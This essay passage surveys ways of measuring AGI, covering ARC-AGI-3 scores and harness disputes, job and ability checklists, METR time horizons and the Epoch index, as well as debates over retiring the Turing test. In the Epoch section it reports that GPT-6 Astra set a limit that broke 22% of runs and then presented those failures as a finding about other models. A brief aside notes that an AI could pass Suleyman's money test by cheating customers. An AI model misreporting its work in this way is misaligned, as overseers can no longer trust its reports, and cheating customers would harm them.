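The score depends on how many actions a machine takes compared with people playing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a* actions, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. With a baseline of 10, a machine that takes 20 actions scores 25%. Testers stop a run when it reaches five times the baseline, where completing the level would score only 4%.

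Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A machine that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. It can earn a little extra on a level by beating the baseline, which can make up for wasted moves elsewhere, but its score for a game cannot exceed 100%.

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. It kept only the games that met this standard. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A person picked at random would probably score well below 100%, because many players fail and about half of those who succeed use more actions than the median. A machine that scores 100% is about as efficient as a typical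 successful player, so it does better than a typical player.

The first models to take the test did very badly. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Later that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two newer models. But in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the standard test setup and 99.9% in another, called the provider adapter. Here are the main results on hidden games:

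| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not reported |

The December figures come from Faisal. Mowshowitz gave Claude Fable 5.2 a slightly lower score of 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

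With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models that could finish the games to still need more exploration than people.

The measure counts only actions, so the time a model spends computing between moves doesn't affect its score. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula also leaves out computing costs, though he said other versions could include them.

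### The dispute over test setups

A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it remembers between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected to the benchmark's official harness. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the model with a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the history got too long. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model had got past the first.

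ARC Prize replied that using the same settings for every company keeps the comparison fair. It now reports results from two setups, which it says "answer different evaluation questions". In the standard setup, every model uses the same minimal software and carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup, called the provider adapter, uses the developer's own memory features, such as the two that OpenAI wanted.

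The setup affected GPT-6 Astra's scores more than its reasoning effort did. Across six levels of effort, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. The standard setup is useful for testing whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. But OpenAI has the better argument for comparisons with people, because the human players could remember what they had just been thinking.

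Under Chollet's definition, a harness is part of the initial system, so any part of the solution it contains counts as prior knowledge. The provider adapter contains nothing about the games and adds very little prior knowledge. At the other extreme, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had recorded.

Many harnesses lie between these. Researchers at Duke University built one with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. This suggests the harness supplied strategies suited to some games rather than a general ability to learn.

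The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also takes the 97.1% as evidence that models have no trouble reading the grids. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on the benchmark depend on perception, not planning. The Duke experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because the harness let the model use code to analyse what it had seen, which could have helped with perception too. If perception is the main obstacle, a low score in the standard setup is weak evidence that a model learns inefficiently.

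*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions and use it to plan. That method would suit many unfamiliar problems, but the human players received no such advice. When a game scored below 80, the researchers also ran it again with another model or setting and kept the better result, whereas the human baseline comes from first attempts. They used only the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones.

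### The priors of a language model

In Chollet's formula, the relevant knowledge a language model learned from the internet makes the denominator larger, which lowers its score. This knowledge is part of the system's priors if we are measuring the trained model, while the internet text is part of its experience if we are measuring the process that trained the model. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a model isn't penalised for knowing French history when it solves a grid puzzle.

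Strong priors also make the numerator smaller. The share of the solution missing after training can't be larger than the share missing at the start, so the generalisation difficulty is at most 1 minus the priors. Assuming a skill of 1, as in the earlier table, a model that starts with 90% of the solution to a task can score at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, however quickly it learns the rest. A person who starts with half of the solution could score as much as 1.

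The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only what happens once a game begins, so we don't know how much of the solution to a typical game GPT-6 Astra already had at the start. OpenAI may have trained the model on many similar games, in which case its score would partly reflect that training. The people who set the baseline hadn't practised on ARC-AGI-3 either, but many of them had presumably played other video games for years, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure. The results therefore show that GPT-6 Astra explores new games of this kind very efficiently, but not that it is more intelligent than people by Chollet's formula.

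The priors of small systems are easier to describe. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half, on ARC puzzles alone. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that has no neural network and whose built-in knowledge is code that anyone can read. It scores 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles.

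Vakde argues that ARC-AGI-1 is still an unsolved test of how little data a system needs, if we exclude language models and methods that use large amounts of synthetic training data. On that view, the 67-cent network might be more intelligent than GPT-6.2 Astra over the range of ARC puzzles, despite its much lower score. That would be strange, but Chollet's measure always depends on a range of tasks. If the range also included writing software and proving theorems, the small network would score zero on most tasks.

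### The human standard

Chollet considered the Turing test a red herring for AI research because it leaves the measurement of intelligence to unreliable human judges. The ARC tests don't need judges, but they are still built around human abilities. The puzzles assume human core knowledge, and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 rejected games that too few people could finish. An alien with different innate knowledge might learn very efficiently and still do badly on these tests, much as a helicopter fails French's Seagull Test. Chollet accepted this limit because he wanted to measure human-like intelligence.

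These are still performance tests, because a machine gains nothing by acting like a person. GPT-6 Astra tracked the games in a dense algebraic shorthand that it invented as it played, and it finished levels in about half the usual number of moves. Either habit would have revealed it as a machine in an imitation game, but here using fewer moves helped its score.

Choosing tasks by how well people do also affects what a low score means. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who look for such tasks will find them if they exist. The scores below 1% in March 2026 showed that people were far better at these particular games, but not that models had less than 1% of human intelligence.

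### After the high scores

OpenAI declared the start of the "AGI era" based on GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. It explained that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Chollet reviewed the statement before ARC Prize published it.

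ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, though this position could look like the AI effect. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No fixed set of games could prove that a system has this ability, but failing at games that people learn easily would be evidence that it doesn't.

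Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Chollet's formula could treat invention as one more skill to acquire. Invention will probably be harder to score than a game, because a new idea has no definite end or count of moves.

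## Intelligence as coverage of human abilities and work

A system that learns unfamiliar games quickly may still be unable to keep a company's accounts or remember last week's conversation. Some definitions of AGI therefore start from a list of things people can do and count how many a machine can do. These definitions are versions of the performance criterion, but both the tasks and the pass mark come from humans. The result depends heavily on whether the list consists of jobs, mental abilities or levels of skill.

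### The employment test

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably would measure progress toward passing. Nilsson's *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) gives examples from a list of more than 1,500 job titles, including paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor.

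Nilsson expected colleagues to call the employment test far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those jobs. People do them collectively, but MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggests that probably no single person could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs, so an employment test for one machine is harder than anything we ask of a human. If the test allows a different program for each job, 1,500 specialised programs could pass it together, even if none of them could learn a job outside the list.

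Others have suggested a single household task as a test. In the coffee test, a robot enters an average American house, finds the coffee and the machine, works out what the buttons do and makes a cup. Foresight Institute points out that the job of housekeeper on Nilsson's list already includes this task.

Nilsson's fraction also depends on what we count. If every job title counts equally, "geographer" counts as much as "retail salesperson", though there are far more salespeople. Counting workers or wages instead would give different fractions for the same machine.

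OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is stricter than Nilsson's for each job, since the machine has to outperform people, but it covers only "most" of the work. It also depends on prices. Companies once paid people to add columns of figures, but hardly anyone pays for that work now, so a machine's ability to add doesn't count toward the standard. If automation keeps making work cheap, machines could take over most of what was valuable in 2018 and still not do most of what is valuable later.

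Nilsson noticed a related problem, which is that many jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. According to MIRI, this is why he later asked only whether we can automate a job. Fixing the list of jobs at a certain date would solve both problems.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra likely marked the start of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted that the company gave no result for GDPval, its own test of economic work, so it remains unclear whether the model meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. In April of that year, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) had restated OpenAI's mission without defining AGI.

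### Testing machines on paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. The tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and 220 of these tasks are public, about five per occupation. Experts compare a model's finished work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

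The blind comparison resembles a three-party imitation game, except that the experts judge which piece of work is better rather than which is human. Adding human mistakes therefore doesn't help a model, and a model that outperforms the professionals can win far more than half the comparisons. Experts who recognise a machine's style might still mark it down, so blinding doesn't fully remove the effect of their expectations.

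In 2025 Patwardhan and colleagues found that the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of experts. Results were much worse on the Remote Labor Index, released at about the same time. It uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and its score is the share of projects in which human evaluators judge the machine's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

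Both benchmarks compare machines with professionals, so the gap between their results must come largely from the choice of tasks and how complete the work has to be. The two lead to very different estimates of the share of human work AI can do.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the standards on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*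 (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard.

However, Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find out what models can't do yet. But if an examiner removes every task that models have mastered, the score will stay low no matter how much of the original work the models take over.

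In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and law. This may be a better way to track where the strongest models will matter, but it measures coverage of human work less well because it leaves out work for which those models may be too expensive.

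### Ten mental abilities

Defining intelligence by a list of jobs makes it depend a good deal on specialised training. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead lists abilities that a single educated person has, and defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult".

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100, which doesn't include physical skills.

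| Ability | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
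| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Developers often work around this by putting earlier conversations into the prompt or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" that create an illusion of generality. They are right that long prompts become expensive and fail on work that takes weeks. But if a system with a good database always recalls an address it was given, there is no reason to deny it the points on a performance test, since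 people also use external records such as diaries.

GPT-5 is now an old model, so its 57% is not a good estimate of how the models of late 2026 would score. A score of 100% is also harder to reach than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered every ability tested, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably score less and fall short of "general intelligence" by this standard.

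Weighting the abilities equally is still a choice, because the total depends on where we draw the lines between them. If we merge the two kinds of long-term memory into one ability with their average score, there are nine abilities and GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 61%, even though the model is the same. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. That is good advice, but it means that no single number decides whether a system is AGI.

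*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes a similar approach with a new list of cognitive abilities. It argues that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

### Two systems with the same average

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have something like amnesia. A system that scores 100% in nine of the ten abilities and zero in long-term memory storage would average 90%, the same as a system that scores 90% in all ten.

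Now suppose there are 100 jobs, and 70 of them require a worker to remember new things from one day to the next. Each job also uses several of the remaining abilities, and an employer will accept a machine only if it meets a minimum standard in every ability the job uses.

| Way of scoring | Even system | Forgetful system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 90% |
| Minimum | 90% | 0% |
| Jobs, if employers require 80% | 100 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
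| Jobs, if employers require 95% | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

If an even system and a system with one glaring gap have the same mean score across abilities, the even system still ranks far higher by minimum score. Under the job-based criterion, either can rank higher. A system that is slightly below the required standard in every ability can't do any job, so an employer who needs near-perfect work may prefer the system with the gap, provided the job doesn't depend on the weak ability.

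Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to find a compromise between the mean and the minimum. It uses a family of averages:

((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, low scores count for more, and as *p* goes towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This reduces GPT-4 from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Fourati starts GPT-5 at 58%, though its ten scores above add up to 57.)

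Penalising a missing ability is reasonable, but the size of this penalty depends partly on an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean (the case *p* = 0) zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny number. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16%, which fits a replacement of one-millionth of full marks. One-thousandth would give about 31%, and one-billionth about 8%. The choice of replacement therefore affects GPT-5's final score of 24%.

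Fourati also argues that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support for the 24% figure, because percentages on different tests needn't agree.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing a single threshold with a grid. One side of the grid is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes them as defining by "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". A system can be narrow or general at each level of performance:

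| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None |
| 1, Emerging | About that of an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human |

AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is a narrow Virtuoso under the framework. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes a general system as one that covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that the framework placed the AI systems of around 2024 only at the Emerging level of AGI.

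The grid usefully separates a brilliant Go program from a mediocre all-rounder, which a single score might not do. But it doesn't specify which tasks count, and a general system has to reach its level on only "most" of them. A machine at the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and the first percentile on the rest could therefore count as a Virtuoso. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that Morris and colleagues would have to specify more fully how percentiles translate into levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid allows only two values for generality, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their alternative of five degrees of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered.

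Small changes in the wording of a level can decide whether AGI has arrived. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer", and concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. This definition deliberately leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an article by four academics at the University of California, San Diego and the University of Virginia, who go further and argue that generally intelligent machines already exist and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They are right that a concept can have clear cases without a sharp boundary, but people who disagree about whether memory or physical skill is essential to general intelligence will also disagree about which cases are clear.

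Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) describes this estimate as provisional. Legg's fellow co-founder Demis Hassabis reserves "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects it within two or three years. The two men would be forecasting different things even if they gave the same date, because a typical person doesn't have the full range of human abilities.

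### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete rather than the number of jobs it can do. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed human experts on a set of mostly software tasks. They used each model's results on short and long tasks to estimate the task length at which its success rate would be 50%.

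Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task takes people twice as long, and that its 50% horizon is two hours. Its success rate is then 67% on one-hour tasks and 80% on half-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks that take people about a minute. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore does not show that the model can reliably do two hours of work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes a large gap between the 50% and 80% horizons of real models.

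In 2025 Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent models are harder to measure. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), METR excludes from its trend any model with a horizon above 16 hours, nearly nine times o3's. Presumably there are too few tasks of that length to measure such models well. The hours refer to how long tasks take a human, so, as *The Customer Is the Builder* also warns, a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can work unattended for 16 hours.

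Human time is also an uneven measure of task difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

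For some tasks, the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard the task is for a machine. A model may fail a simple problem about how objects move that a person solves in seconds, while a computer may almost instantly finish a calculation that would take a person weeks. METR's original tasks could also be scored automatically, and developers find it easiest to train models on such tasks. A time horizon is good evidence about that kind of work, but we can't assume that a model has the same horizon for other work, such as planning a wedding.

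### Merging benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, even though few models have been tested on all of them. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and fits all these values together to the known results. A model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, and higher on an easier one. If two models have both been tested on one benchmark, that shared result helps make their results on other benchmarks comparable, much as an exam taken by two students at different schools helps compare their other grades.

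The numbers on the scale are set by convention. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures everything else from these, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and Hong reported a few days later that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Fable 5.2 is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scores don't make it 16% more intelligent than GPT-5, since the zero is arbitrary.

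Estimates can also shift. Epoch's November brief gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 169, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave it 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower overall in Lee's analysis but three points higher on software engineering, so a programmer choosing between them by overall score would have picked the model that was weaker at programming.

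The index solves a problem with individual benchmarks, which become useless for comparison once the best models get nearly everything right. But it measures how a model compares with other models, not how much of what people can do the model covers. The two models that topped the index in November were the ones that failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees.

### A fortune and a theory

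Some proposals replace the list with one achievement that would require many abilities. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposes giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The AI would have to design products, negotiate with manufacturers and run advertising, but people could open a bank account, sign contracts and approve certain steps. Suleyman says the test is meant to show what a machine can achieve, not whether it is intelligent "as such".

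The test is hard to prepare for by memorising answers, but the result depends heavily on luck. If an AI has a 2% chance of succeeding and a company runs 100 separate attempts, there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. Most intelligent people would also fail, so failure is weak evidence that an AI lacks intelligence. A machine could presumably pass by cheating its customers, unless the examiner checks how it made the money.

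Hassabis, whose timeline for AGI is reported in the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), has proposed testing a system's capacity for discovery by training it only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence of originality, because we know the right answer and the system can't have read it if the cut-off is properly enforced.

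The cut-off would be difficult to enforce because later editions and commentaries could leak the answer into the training data. The machine would also start with part of the discovery already made. By 1911 Einstein had linked gravity with acceleration and argued that gravity bends light, and mathematicians had worked out much of the geometry he would need. An examiner who asks for a new theory of gravity supplies another part by choosing the problem. Even so, passing would be far beyond almost any physicist, so the test is a very demanding sufficient condition for intelligence but is useless as a necessary condition.

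### Training for the list

A published list of tasks gives developers something to aim at. Hong and colleagues compare training a model for such a list to teaching a student to pass the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that their list describes kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can reword the questions or invent new ones. This helps against memorised answers, but not if developers train a model on thousands of invented questions of each listed kind and neglect everything else.

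The objection is much weaker against a test of real work. If a company trains a machine to be a paralegal and it does everything a paralegal does, an employer has no reason to complain. The objection applies again when someone infers from the paralegal work that the machine can learn other jobs. To check that, we need to know how it does on a job its developers didn't prepare it for, which is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure.

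### The human yardstick

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that human tests take a human test-taker for granted, because people designed them to tell humans apart, not to assess a radically different intelligence. A law exam doesn't check whether candidates can remember a client's name until the next day, because practically all of them can, so a machine might pass without that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by including many tasks that people find easy, but they still have to guess which basic abilities a machine might lack.

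These lists also give no credit for abilities that people don't have. A machine that could do something useful that no person can, but couldn't judge a rhythm or recall a film, would lose points for those failures without gaining any for its unusual ability. Supporters can fairly reply that AGI means roughly human-level ability, so people are the right standard. That reply defends the lists as definitions of AGI, but as definitions of intelligence they have the fault French found in the Seagull Test, even though they test whether a machine can match human abilities rather than human behavior.

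Davis adds that new technology often changes how a whole job is done instead of copying the person who did it. Nilsson's list includes the job of dishwasher, and a dishwashing machine does much of that job without any intelligence, by spraying hot water inside a closed box.

Economic value can therefore be poor evidence of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about the iPhone, which has earned billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, a standard that a narrow but popular product might meet. Such a product would have more trouble meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming people at most valuable work. A machine that could take over most jobs, including ones its makers hadn't foreseen, would be strong evidence of general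 ability, regardless of its price.

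## How the field changed its standard and what its tests can prove

Few AI researchers measured their programs by playing Turing's game. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues proposed the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. They described the problem as getting a machine to do things we would call intelligent if a person did them. Gonçalves traces this definition to Turing and says McCarthy and Minsky never considered running the game.

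McCarthy and Minsky's definition uses human behavior to determine which tasks count, but a machine can do them in its own way and doesn't have to pass for a human. This makes the definition closer to the performance criterion than to the imitation criterion. For example, a person who added 34957 and 70764 instantly would seem clever, so a machine that does so meets the standard, even though its speed would reveal to an interrogator that it isn't human.

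### From ELIZA to benchmarks

Weizenbaum shifted the question from whether a machine could learn to converse like a person, as Turing had asked, to how little a program had to do before people credited it with intelligence. In 1962 he published an article called "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", and in 1966 he described his ELIZA experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test".

The historian Gonçalves argues that this reinterpretation led to the practical contests and to most of the later criticism of the test. The Loebner Prize supports the claim about contests, since PC Therapist, a program much like ELIZA, won it in each of the first three years. The claim about criticism seems too strong. Shannon and McCarthy described a lookup machine in 1956, ten years before the ELIZA paper, and French's complaint that the test excludes intelligent non-humans would hold even if nobody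 had mistaken a simple program for a person.

In 1995 Minsky urged Loebner to revoke the prize, calling the contest an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign". The same year, Hayes and Ford told a major AI conference that the Turing test itself was harmful.

Researchers came to rely on benchmarks instead, probably for convenience rather than because of these arguments. A team can run a benchmark on every new version of a program without recruiting interrogators, and can see small improvements. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models published in 2023, takes its name from the phrase "Beyond the Imitation Game".

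### The dispute over retiring the test

On 2 October 2025, the Royal Society in London marked the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. According to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, the speakers agreed that the test was an unhelpful distraction, mainly because people are too easily fooled. Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, called their judgment "fairly unanimous". The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that the half-life of Turing's should be fairly short.

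Elizabeth Gibney covered the event for *Nature*. In *AI language models killed the Turing test*, Wolsky summarises Gibney's article as reporting that researchers would rather ask what AI can do safely and usefully.

The argument from gullibility is weaker than the speakers suggested. ELIZA impressed people who talked only to it, but interrogators in Jones and Bergen's three-party test correctly identified it as the machine 77% of the time, because they could compare it with a person. Similar interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in most of its games, so gullibility alone can't explain its success.

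Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, said instead that language models make the test irrelevant because they are "just sequence prediction machines". Like Block's objection to his lookup machine, hers is about how the system works. But Block's machine only had to find a stored reply, while predicting the next word of a proof or a detective story can take a good deal of reasoning. We therefore can't judge how simple a system's processing is from the fact that it makes predictions.

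The test's defenders disagree about whether machines have passed it. Gonçalves accepts that they now do, and thinks this taught us something about how abilities improve once a model has enough data and computing power. The Canterbury researchers reject recent claims of a pass, and hold that nobody can dismiss the test before running it as Turing described. They tried to run it that way, but they used one older model with a poor prompt, so their result doesn't settle whether a current model would pass.

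A conference at King's College, Cambridge, later that October took a milder view than the London speakers. King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight* reports a consensus that the test was not "dead" but had become a limiting metaphor. In August 2026 seven researchers, including Hernández-Orallo, proposed three replacements in *Science*, which CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises:

- Diversity: whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role.
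- Partnership: whether working with it empowers people, or makes them dependent and less skilled.
- Systemicity: whether using it benefits society as a whole over time.

These are good questions to ask before deploying a system, but the proposal replaces the question of whether the system is intelligent, as well as the test for it. A pair of reading glasses suits its role, empowers its wearer and benefits society, so good answers aren't evidence of intelligence.

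### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

By contrast, in a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does. Their main argument, quoted in Daily Nous, is that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. They don't think any single test is decisive, but they think the combined evidence supports their conclusion.

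Language models need far more data than children to learn a language, and Chollet would count this against them by his definition of intelligence. Chen and colleagues reject this criticism, arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true, but it shows only that the two have equal skill, and we might still think the faster learner more intelligent.

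Their treatment of bodies is also awkward. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then say that requiring a body is anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, points out that the definition is itself anthropocentric. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, a system without a body can't do it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough lookup table would meet the definition. He also compared judging intelligence to recognising fruit in a shop, where a glance is normally enough unless the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, he argued, behaviour that shows intelligence in a person may not show it in a machine built to produce that behaviour.

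Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters, because it can lower our initial probability that a machine is intelligent and raise the chance that an unintelligent one would pass. But he went further and said that language models *prove* that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the universe. They prove this only if we already know that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

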